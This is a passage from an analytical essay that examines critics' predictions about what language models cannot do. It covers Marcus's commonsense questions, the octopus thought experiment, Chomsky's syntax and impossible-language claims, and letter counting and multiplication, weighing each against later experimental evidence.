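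This reply is about robustness, which Marcus had raised before. In January 2020 he complained that GPT-2's answers varied wildly, and the August article with Davis called GPT-3's performance "unreliable". His examples were thin, but he had a fair excuse. Without proper access to the model, he and Davis had managed only about 150 tests, which he said was enough for "a pretty good hunch".

Still, the reply is hard to test, because it isn't obvious what would count as qualitative change if better answers to every question on a list don't. Marcus did suggest a test, offering to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in GPT-4 within a day. But a critic who tries enough questions can find failures even in an accurate model. If a model answers 99% of everyday questions correctly, a critic who tries 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.99^300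 ≈ 0.95), and one who tries 2,000 should find about 20. A model with 50% accuracy should produce 20 failures in about 40 questions, so a list of 20 failures alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

When Davis added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, GPT-3 answered that a cow that died yesterday would be alive again in nine months, after the old cow was buried and a new one was born. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) called his results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", though not drastically so, and said he had left out about ten correct answers to versions of one story. A reader who sees only the cow example will overestimate how often GPT-3 went wrong.

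### GPT-4 and the benchmark that should have stayed hard

The psychologist Pinker, a fellow nativist, was asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found in the previous one. He answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He added that success would not show that such models were approaching general intelligence.

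The doubt that models could answer these questions was misplaced. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly, including those about the keys, the broken bottle and the present for Jack. The only help was a general instruction to complete the prompts in 50 words or fewer, so this was a better test than trying wordings until one worked.

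By then the questions had been on the web for up to three years. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Another doubted that contamination would help, wrongly saying that the posts by Marcus and Alexander showed only the models' bad answers. Alexander's post prints correct answers with tick marks beside them, and Marcus and Davis explained how to get the table through the door. Better evidence for GPT-4 came from a commenter who reworded a couple of the questions and found that it did just as well, though two questions are a small sample. GPT-4 probably could do this kind of task, given how much the 2022 version had already improved at the less random half of it, staying on the subject and finishing the story sensibly.

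A commenter in the same thread of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* defended Marcus by pointing to the classes of problem he had described. Another replied that if some class of problem stays hard for language models, "someone should be able to build a benchmark" on which they keep doing badly. The original poster had asked for much the same thing, a set of prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and mostly still work on GPT-5.

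The objection is a good one. A class of questions can stay hard because models keep failing a fair sample of it, or only because a determined critic can still find a failure somewhere. Repeated failure on a fair sample would support Marcus's theory, but his 2022 bet was about whether a critic could still find failures. He and Davis never offered their list as a fair sample, and they "firmly discourage" anyone from measuring progress with it. The eclipse questions might have been a better start, since two versions of GPT-3 had failed them.

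After GPT-4 appeared, Marcus tweeted that there was "zero doubt" it was better than GPT-3, but complained that it could not understand the word "third". He also wrote that OpenAI's secrecy about the training data left people with "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his reply to Alexander, because someone who can name six classes of problem that will stay hard does have a way of anticipating failures.

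### Which ChatGPT?

In February 2025 the argument depended on which model Marcus had used. In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, he asked the "latest (unpaid) version of ChatGPT" for some basic tables. It began well, but its table of the populations and incomes of American states left out several states. He concluded that the reliability problems had persisted through two years of massive investment.

The free version ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the previous May. A critic of Marcus who paid $20 a month gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model, and it listed all 50 states and added a column for population density. Marcus had asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. The critic ran out of patience and tried American states instead, which also worked. The critic didn't check every figure and expected some to be wrong.

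Marcus had accurately described a product that many people used, and he had named it. But a failure by the free model can't show that the technology has stalled when a better model is already on sale. o1's success doesn't refute everything he had said, either. His 2022 claim was about large models on their own, and he made an exception for hybrids that add symbolic rules. o1 was not such a hybrid, but its reinforcement learning meant that it was not simply a bigger GPT-3. That same month, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) described his target as "pure scaling", the idea that more data and computing power would be enough, and said he had long thought it "unlikely to succeed". That forecast is narrower than the one many of his opponents attribute to him.

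### Marcus in 2026

In November, Marcus (2026) still said in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models lacked reliability, but his evidence was now a set of studies in which companies had earned little from using them. He allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. A company's returns depend on prices, competition and management as well as on the model's mistakes, so they test his theory much less directly than the question about the keys in the pub.

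Marcus had also become more worried about harm. In September, he called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) because the leading companies were doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous". Later that month he told PBS News that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). This is compatible with his older view, since an unreliable system can do great damage once people depend on it. But a model can also be dangerous because it is capable, and the questions about grape juice were not designed to distinguish between these two dangers.

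## Two claims from linguists: the octopus and the stubborn John

Marcus collected mistakes and looked for what they had in common, whereas two groups of linguists started from a theory of language and drew conclusions about what models could learn. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn meaning from text alone. In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that we can learn nothing about how people acquire language from how ChatGPT does. Both groups gave examples that a reader could type into a model.

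### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

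O can manage small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A may well accept this reply, but only because she reads meaning into it. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller claim that O can't help her, and that she would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

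Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she kept having the same argument on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. Koller suggested writing it up as a peer-reviewed paper to end the argument, but Bender said the paper did not end it.

### A thesis about meaning and a prediction about answers

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use e to get across. Understanding e means working out i. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out that the speaker wants a particular window opened. The listener starts from the standing meaning of the words, which is the same in every context, and then uses knowledge of the situation to guess the intent.

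Text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a system that has seen only one half of each pair cannot learn the relation. This goes further than LeCun's argument from missing text, because it applies to every word and not just to facts that people leave out. It also implies, as they point out, that more text would not help, however long the octopus listened.

The thesis could be true even if a model never wrote anything wrong. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect and argued that the man still didn't understand them. Bender and Koller explicitly went further and predicted that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it couldn't connect its words to the world.

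They predicted this because people always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". That assumes that a system without meaning has to memorise its answers. Training could instead teach the system a procedure that also works on inputs it has never seen.

The general prediction that the model will fail some test is very hard to contradict, because however many tests a model passes, there could be another it would fail. But Bender and Koller also named specific tasks, and in two appendices they tried them on GPT-2.

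### Bears, sticks and three plus five

For the bear, they used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one. In their prompt, a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he only has sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what he can do. They printed the first five continuations:

- Punch the bear with one stick, run to the store, and give the bear the rest of the sticks once it has gone.
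- Go back to civilisation and get a gun.
- Place the sticks over your head, so that your heart stops and you feel no fear.
- "#YouCanDoIt", followed by a news item about police finding a small grizzly.
- Strap the sticks to your chest and run away.

Bender and Koller had also tried other characters, including Crocodile Dundee, whose advice was to hug the bear and die. They said that Robinson and the survivalist got the best results.

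The arithmetic prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation never reached a number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings. They based this claim of impossibility, which covers models of any size or date, on their thesis about meaning.

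The claim was already wrong when the paper appeared in July 2020. That May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. Given some worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. A model could have memorised "three plus five equals eight", but there are about a million sums of two numbers below 1,000. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit additions in its test and found fewer than 1% of them. Some of GPT-3's mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which is an error in calculating an answer rather than recalling it.

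The evidence on the bear is much weaker. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, reviewed the dispute that July in a blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus*. He reported that Gwern gave GPT-3 several of the appendix prompts, and that it got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear "with some cajoling". Michael thought the need for cajoling partly supported Bender and Koller's point, since GPT-3 was hardly a helpful conversation partner if it needed such careful prompting. He also suspected that GPT-3 was roughly recalling official advice for hikers, whereas the story was about coping with a new situation.

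The second objection is stronger than the first. Bender and Koller had also tried several prompts and kept the best. A poor answer from GPT-2 didn't show much anyway, because a web page could plausibly continue with a news item about a bear. The octopus had practised exactly the job it later had to do, whereas asking GPT-2 for survival advice takes it "out-of-task", as Michael put it.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, changed the story so that relying on recall counts less against the octopus. They agreed that an octopus that had read only A and B's messages couldn't generalise beyond them. But they asked whether, if it had also been connected to a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years, it was really so unrealistic that it might suggest something reasonably creative to do with the sticks. Bender and Koller can't reply that this octopus has read too much, because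 they had said that the amount of text made no difference.

Nobody appears to have repeated the bear test on later models with a fixed prompt and published all the answers. Today's chatbots would not be a clean test, because their makers also train them on people's ratings of answers, and Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than string prediction. segyges, in *polly wants a better argument*, adds that every major frontier model since at least GPT-4 has also trained on material other than text. The exemption helps protect the thesis from recent successes, but it also means the thesis has little bearing on the systems people now use. GPT-3's sums remain the best evidence against the prediction because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text.

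### Two authors, two replies

According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Bender wrote in the conference's online chat that the story was meant to show "what is missing" from the octopus's input, and therefore from a language model's. The point wasn't really whether O could fool A. She added that people can't help perceiving meaning when they read a language they know well. People did this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules, so an answer that seems meaningful doesn't show that the system understood anything.

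Koller defended the prediction, whereas his co-author treated output as irrelevant. He agreed with a participant's summary of the claim, that some test will always tell the two kinds of system apart, and wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had seen only text.

Bender's reply would be enough if the paper had contained only the thesis, but she and Koller had also offered GPT-2's bad advice as a sign that it didn't know what the prompt meant. If bad answers are evidence that a model doesn't know what a prompt means, good answers must be some evidence that it does. Michael thought the appendix was weak evidence for the thesis, but he also warned that distrust of good answers can become a "grand excuse" for a sceptic to dismiss anything a model does.

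He gave an example from a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of pronoun questions designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She was largely right, because other researchers found flaws that made the questions easier than intended. But someone who gives this answer about every test is no longer making a prediction.

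Bender and Koller came close to doing so with translation. Researchers had begun training translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, although Bar-Hillel had thought it obviously did.

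Bender has not conceded. New York Magazine's *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of her published after ChatGPT's release, introduced the octopus paper as an "I-told-you-so". In 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that the shift towards chatbots, or "synthetic text-extruding machines", was "a dead end". That is a judgement about the direction of research and doesn't address the sums. In the same article, Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, recalled setting out to show his group that GPT-3 would fail some logic questions and was only "a party trick". After trying repeatedly, he had to admit that it was much more than that, though his expectation was easier to give up because he had not published it.

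### What is left without the prediction

A model that has processed only text can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects. Neither could a person who could communicate only by telegraph, but no one would conclude that this person doesn't know what "coconut" means. The more interesting question is how much a text-only model would still have to learn if someone gave it a camera.

Michael imagined an octopus that has never seen a colour. It has learned from messages how to place every colour word on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It then visits A, who shows it what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like. It can now recognise lavender, although nobody has ever pointed out anything lavender to it. Michael asks where it learned the word, and says the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted something similar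 in the chat. She wrote that once a system has a "toe hold", it can in principle combine this with the structure of language "to get a long ways".

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They represented colours as numerical codes for red, green and blue, gave models some codes with their names, then asked them to name other colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 model named several of the new colours correctly. The codes are a kind of text, so GPT-3 still hadn't seen any colours. But a few examples should not have helped it name new ones if all it had learned about colour words was which other words they appear with.

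Bender and Koller's own example from programming supports the same conclusion. They imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. They called this test "ridiculous", because code alone doesn't show what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues objected that programmers also write unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. But Michael pointed out that a line such as "assertEquals(f(x)," usually continues with the value of f at x. To predict the next token there, a model has to work out what the function returns, and no developer needs to tell it that the line is special. Othello-GPT recovered the board from a list of moves by the same mechanism.

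Later models can do much of this. In *CRUXEval* (2024), Gu and colleagues asked models what short Python functions would return. GPT-4 got 81% right when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4 was trained on tutorials and worked examples as well as code, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about a model trained on Java alone, but it suggests that the claim was about a kind of training that hardly anyone uses.

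A narrower thesis survives, which is that text doesn't supply the link between words and things the reader can see or touch. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that it is a mistake to call this link "understanding", as though there were only one kind. They describe someone carrying a heavy load towards a door and calling out "door!" One listener can use the word correctly in sentences, another can point to the door, and a third realises that the speaker wants help and opens it. If understanding were only recognising the speaker's intent, they add, a scripted program for booking restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that does well on reading tests.

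This is also the most useful way to separate understanding from correct output. If a model keeps answering new questions correctly, it somehow has whatever those questions require. Someone who says it still doesn't understand needs to say which ability is missing. If the missing ability is pointing at a coconut, the claim is clear and probably right about text-only models. If no behaviour could ever reveal the missing ability, the claim is the same kind as Searle's, and the examples about bears and arithmetic can't support it.

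### Too stubborn to talk to

In March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times published the essay *The false promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). Noam Chomsky is one of the most influential linguists of the past century, Ian Roberts is a linguist at Cambridge, and Jeffrey Watumull was working on AI at a technology company. The essay used the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as its example.

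In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would be the one talking. Without "Bill", the sentence is about other people talking to John, and it means that he is too stubborn for others to reason with. English speakers make this switch without noticing, but a learner that worked by analogy might get it wrong. "John ate" is "John ate an apple" without "an apple", and it means that John ate something. By the same pattern, "John is too stubborn to talk to" would mean that John refuses to talk to someone.

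Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict, incorrectly" that the sentence has this second meaning. Because they wrote "may well", a correct answer doesn't strictly contradict them. They were less cautious about the reason, writing that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" and that correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data".

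ChatGPT was free to use, so readers tried it. The answers they posted gave the right meaning, that John is so stubborn that it is hard or pointless to talk to him. GPT-4, released six days after the essay, also got it right. These were single answers posted online, not a proper test, but the authors could easily have run the same check before publishing.

The sentence is a poor test anyway, because a model could have learned the explanation from existing texts. Chomsky used the sentence in *Knowledge of Language* in 1986, together with the comparison with eating an apple, and other linguists have discussed it since. New pairs of sentences would be better evidence. For example, the surgeon would perform the operation in "the surgeon is too nervous to operate" but undergo it in "the surgeon is too nervous to operate on". People usually write about surgeons performing operations, so a model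 that relied on word association would tend to get the second sentence wrong.

The unhedged claim about explaining syntax has held up worse than the hedged one. When linguists asked GPT-4 to analyse sentences, it could recognise ambiguities and correct its own mistakes, though not reliably. Critics still dispute how deep this ability is. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Marcus, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. As worded, the title reports a failure of a product whose underlying model changes every few months, so it doesn't vindicate the 2023 claim that language models "cannot" explain syntax.

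### Languages that nobody could learn

Chomsky and colleagues also wrote in the essay that these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility", a claim that researchers could test much more thoroughly. Most critics of language models predict that the models will fail at something, but these critics said that they succeed at too much. Researchers could therefore contradict the claim by finding a language that a model learns badly.

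Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can acquire. For example, no known language forms its negatives by putting "not" after the third word of the sentence, whatever that word is. The rule would be easy to program, but human grammar depends on phrases, not on counting words. Chomsky argues that if a machine learns languages with such rules as easily as it learns English, its success with English doesn't help explain why human languages are the way they are.

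Some evidence supported the claim when he made it. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020), Mitchell and Bowers had trained an older type of network on English with its word order reversed or scrambled, and found that it could still learn to match verbs with their subjects. But they had not tested the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT.

Julie Kallini, Potts and three colleagues did so in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made altered copies of a collection of English text about as large as what a child might hear. In some copies, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length. In others, they reversed all or part of each sentence. A third group used a counting rule that put the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb instead of right next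 to it. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version and compared how quickly the models learned.

Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The models learned ordinary English fastest. Random shuffling produced the worst results, while reversal and the counting rule differed less from ordinary English. The models learned the counting rule, but less well than the normal one. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the claim of "equal facility" was wrong.

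Random shuffling makes a language harder for any learner, because nobody can predict a random order. Ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling can add at most log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits of uncertainty to a ten-word sentence, or about 2.2 bits per word. That alone can multiply perplexity by 2^2.2, or about 4.6, so a bad score on random shuffles doesn't show that GPT-2 has anything like a human preference. The fixed shuffles are a fairer test. Anyone who knows the rule can undo them, so they add no uncertainty. A learner with no preferences and unlimited data would do as well on them as on English, but GPT-2 did worse.

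Tim Hunter identified a different problem in his reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2025). Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence. In the normal version, the marker comes immediately after the verb, and a rule that places it zero words after the verb describes this just as well as a rule about phrases. GPT-2 may therefore just prefer short distances to long ones. Showing that it prefers human-like rules would require comparing a counting rule with a phrase-based rule that puts the marker equally far from the verb.

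### The same small model, with different results

*Anything Goes?* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, went beyond English by training GPT-2 models on 12 languages from four families and on impossible versions of them. A real language was mostly easier for the models than its own altered versions, but some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. Yang and colleagues also rearranged phrases such as "these three red books", whose four words can be ordered in 24 ways, some of which are not the normal order in any known language. Perplexity didn't separate the orders that exist from those that don't, but a test of how well the models generalised did. They concluded that the models share some human preferences, in a weaker form.

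Xu and colleagues chose harder cases in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025). They altered English and Japanese slightly to break the usual correlations between word-order rules. Their models often learned these versions more slowly but ended up about equally good on some measures. Whether this supports Chomsky depends on whether "equal facility" refers to the speed of learning or the final result.

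Ziv and colleagues sided with Chomsky in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). They applied Kallini's method to more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that GPT-2 learned most of the impossible versions as easily as the originals. They also looked for a measure that would separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones, and didn't find one. Luo, Ramscar and Love had reported a similar result in 2024. Models they trained on scientific text spelled backwards predicted the results of neuroscience experiments about as well as models trained on normal text.

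Taken literally, the essay's claim is false, since nobody disputes that some fixed ways of scrambling English make it harder for GPT-2 to learn. But Chomsky needs only a weaker claim, that the models' preferences don't match the limits on human languages, and the evidence for that is fairly good. If Chomsky is right about children, a learner that slightly prefers real languages but still masters most of the others is not much like a child. His view of children is hard to check, because researchers can't raise children on impossible languages. It is also unclear how far these results apply to ChatGPT, which is vastly larger than the GPT-2 models in the experiments.

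Chomsky repeated the claim in interviews in the spring of 2023. He had a severe stroke that June, months before Kallini and colleagues released their paper, so his silence is not evidence of what he thought of it. Neither Roberts nor Watumull appears to have published a reply to the experiments, or to the readers who tried the sentence about John. Ziv's co-author Roni Katzir, a linguist who had already defended Chomsky's approach against claims that language models refute it, responded by helping to run new experiments. Bender and Koller's supporters could also run new experiments on the coconut catapult, using a model trained only on text and a device nobody has described before.

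## Counting letters and multiplying long numbers

Questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or what 127 × 82 equals have one correct answer, whereas people can disagree about whether a model's advice on fighting a bear is good. Counting and calculating are therefore good tests of a claim about language models, provided the claim specifies how long the problem is and whether the model may write out its working or use a calculator. Most of the claims below don't specify these conditions.

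### How a model reads "strawberry"

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread on social media around mid-2024, according to Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly*. Most models answered two.

A model receives numbers that stand for tokens, not the letters of a word. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) shows that GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". To say straight away how many r's the word contains, the model must have learned that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, and then add them up. People rarely write such facts down, so training gives the model little reason to learn them. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out that if the model is wrong about even one token, its total will usually be wrong however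 well it adds.

Spelling the word out avoids this problem. When the model writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y with separators, each letter normally becomes a separate token, and the model can count the r's at the third, eighth and ninth positions. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) suggests using two prompts, one to list the letters and another to count the r's in the list. GPT-4o then answered three. The first version of o1, which OpenAI had code-named Strawberry, answered correctly without this help, though it took about 22 seconds.

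Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty is due to tokens. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), Xu and Ma made models read the word in question one character at a time. The models still made errors, so Xu and Ma rejected the usual explanation that tokenization causes them. Larni, Nahed and colleagues found evidence for that explanation in *SyntaxBench* (2026), when they asked eight open-weight models how many characters various strings contained. Without a chain of thought, the models answered correctly for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but only 46.2% of those that took six or more.

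Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain the fall by itself. Larni and colleagues' random strings are better evidence, because they matched the English words in length. A tokeniser cuts random letters into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so the model's input is closer to individual letters. Across all the study's tasks, 25 of the 197 comparisons between English and random strings showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokens probably matter, but something else goes wrong as well. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found that a network's early layers often encode the number of characters and its last layers suppress it.

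### Who said never

No well-known researcher seems to have written that a language model would never count the letters in a word. The claim mostly circulated as a joke or without an author. VentureBeat's *The strawberrry problem* called letter counting a "fundamental limitation", but said ChatGPT would probably get it right if asked to use Python.

Researchers who published counting errors were generally reporting failures rather than making predictions, as Marcus was in his trophy example. Konstantine Arkoudas's *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) has a sweeping title, but its counting examples concern only that model. In one, Arkoudas greeted GPT-4 five times, then told it that his girlfriend had sent three of the greetings and asked how many were his. GPT-4 miscounted the greetings as seven, subtracted three, and answered four.

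Claims about calculation are easier to trace. In January 2023, Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the calculating service Wolfram|Alpha, wrote about ChatGPT in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had given him wrong answers for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo and for 3 to the power 73, a number with 35 digits. Wolfram said that without "really understanding the math" it was "basically impossible for ChatGPT to reliably get the right answer". In reply to people who expected a big enough network to be able to do anything, he wrote that basic facts about computation "make it clear it ultimately can't".

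Wolfram was mainly thinking of computational irreducibility, which means that for some processes the only way to find the outcome is to run every step. Such processes exist, but they aren't a reason to think a model can't multiply. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² small steps, and a model that writes them down doesn't skip any. His stronger argument was that, in practice, machine learning tends to get stuck at something like 95% accuracy, which is too inaccurate for arithmetic.

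Gary Marcus came closest to calling multiplication impossible for language models in *Math is hard* (October 2023). He discussed MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus wrote that it was "never, ever getting to a complete, abstract, reliable representation" of multiplication. He allowed that a hybrid might work, "but LLMs on their own remain stuck".

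His claim is partly about whether a model multiplies reliably, which anyone can test by giving it multiplication problems. It is also about whether the model has an abstract representation of multiplication, which correct answers alone can't settle because it depends on the model's internal workings.

### Hahn's theorem about parity

Many statements that transformers can't count are based on a theorem in Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2020. Hahn studied a task called PARITY, in which a network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any one bit changes the right answer, so a network that ignores even one bit will make mistakes.

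A transformer combines information from different positions in the text through units called attention heads. Hahn's strongest result assumes hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the position that scores highest. His proof goes like this:

1. Choose a small share of the bits and fix their values so that they attract the attention of the first layer's heads. Those heads now ignore nearly all the other bits.
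2. Do the same for each later layer. The network has a fixed number of layers, so one can do all this and still leave, say, 90% of the bits free.
3. The output now depends on at most c bits, where c stays the same however long the string is.
4. Take a string with more than c free bits and flip one that has no influence. The right answer changes but the network's answer doesn't, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

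Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which real models use and which spreads weight over many positions. Under some assumptions, the network's answers approach a coin toss as the string gets longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a soft-attention transformer that solves PARITY perfectly. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside the network, can keep the network's confidence high. But they set the parameters by hand, and training might never find such settings.

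Hahn's two results concern a network of fixed size that must handle strings of unlimited length, so neither implies that language models will never count. "Strawberry" has ten letters, and the theorem does not rule out a network large enough to handle every string of ten letters, or of ten thousand.

The theorem also assumes that the network answers without writing anything first. If it may write, then for the string 1101 it can write "odd" after the first bit, "even" after the second, "even" after the third and "odd" after the last. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so a longer string needs more steps but no more work per step. Hahn pointed out that Pérez and colleagues had studied transformers that may produce any number of intermediate tokens. They had proved that such a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose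 computer.

Haotian Ye and colleagues later proved that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems in a harder class, because it turns one large problem into a sequence of small ones. In Quanta Magazine's January 2025 article *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Ye warned that the proof only shows what is possible, and that a trained model may not manage it. The same article describes proofs by Binghui Peng and colleagues that, for any given transformer, some problems are too large to solve. Peng added that a bigger model can solve much harder problems, but that it will fail again if the problems grow too. Because this limit rises as models get bigger, it can't support a claim that language models will never do a particular sum.

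### Faith and Fate

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues made the most careful case that multiplication shows a deep weakness in language models. GPT-4 got 59% of their three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 4% when both numbers had four digits, according to Quanta Magazine.

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications to see whether more training would help. It became almost perfect at new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed at other sizes. Its training included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems, yet it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Training it on the written steps as well didn't help with unfamiliar sizes.

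They explained this as pattern matching. The calculation for a long multiplication is a network of small results that feed into one another, and they proposed that a model gets the answer by matching pieces of this network to pieces it has seen in training. Three findings supported this explanation. Pieces of the calculation appeared in the training data more often for problems that the model got right. The models were also good at the first and last digits of an answer, which one can mostly guess from the first and last digits of the two numbers. In a set of four-digit by two-digit problems, 82% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, which suggests that the model hadn't used the working to get the answer.

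They then argued mathematically that models would do worse on longer problems. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. They concluded that "transformers will rapidly fail with increasing n".

The formula is correct, but it applies equally to a person working on paper, and it can't be used to predict the length at which a model will fail. If ε falls to 0.01%, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error rises to 95%. The formula also makes little allowance for a model noticing and correcting its mistakes, which matters again in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

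The formula also doesn't fit GPT-4's results very well. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If the error rate per product were constant, 59% accuracy on the three-digit problems would imply about 39% on the four-digit ones (0.59^(16/9) ≈ 0.39). This estimate leaves out the additions, but their number grows at a similar rate. GPT-4 scored 4% on the four-digit problems, so it probably wasn't carrying out the school method with occasional slips. This is evidence against the calculation about accumulating errors, but it fits the explanation about pattern matching.

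### Multiplying with written steps and without them

A model that works through the steps gets much further. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng posted results for multiplications of up to 20 digits by 20. GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits by four, whereas o1 had decent accuracy up to nine by nine. Accuracy still fell as the numbers grew, as Dziri and colleagues had predicted. But multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 one-digit products, so the collapse at four digits was a limit of GPT-4 and similar models, not of every model that writes one token at a time.

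A transformer can also learn to multiply without writing steps if researchers change its training. UChicago Data Science's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a small two-layer network that failed completely under standard training. Researchers added a training objective that taught it to track running sums, and its accuracy rose to 99%. They found that the network stored partial products and retrieved them as needed. This is awkward for Marcus, who had written of MathGLM that "the LLM never induces such an algorithm". The small network did learn something like one, though it needed the added objective and was not a general language model.

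Handling longer numbers than those in the training data is a separate problem, and researchers have made some progress on it too, at least for addition. Quanta Magazine reports that Tom Goldstein and colleagues labelled each digit with its position. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the labels.

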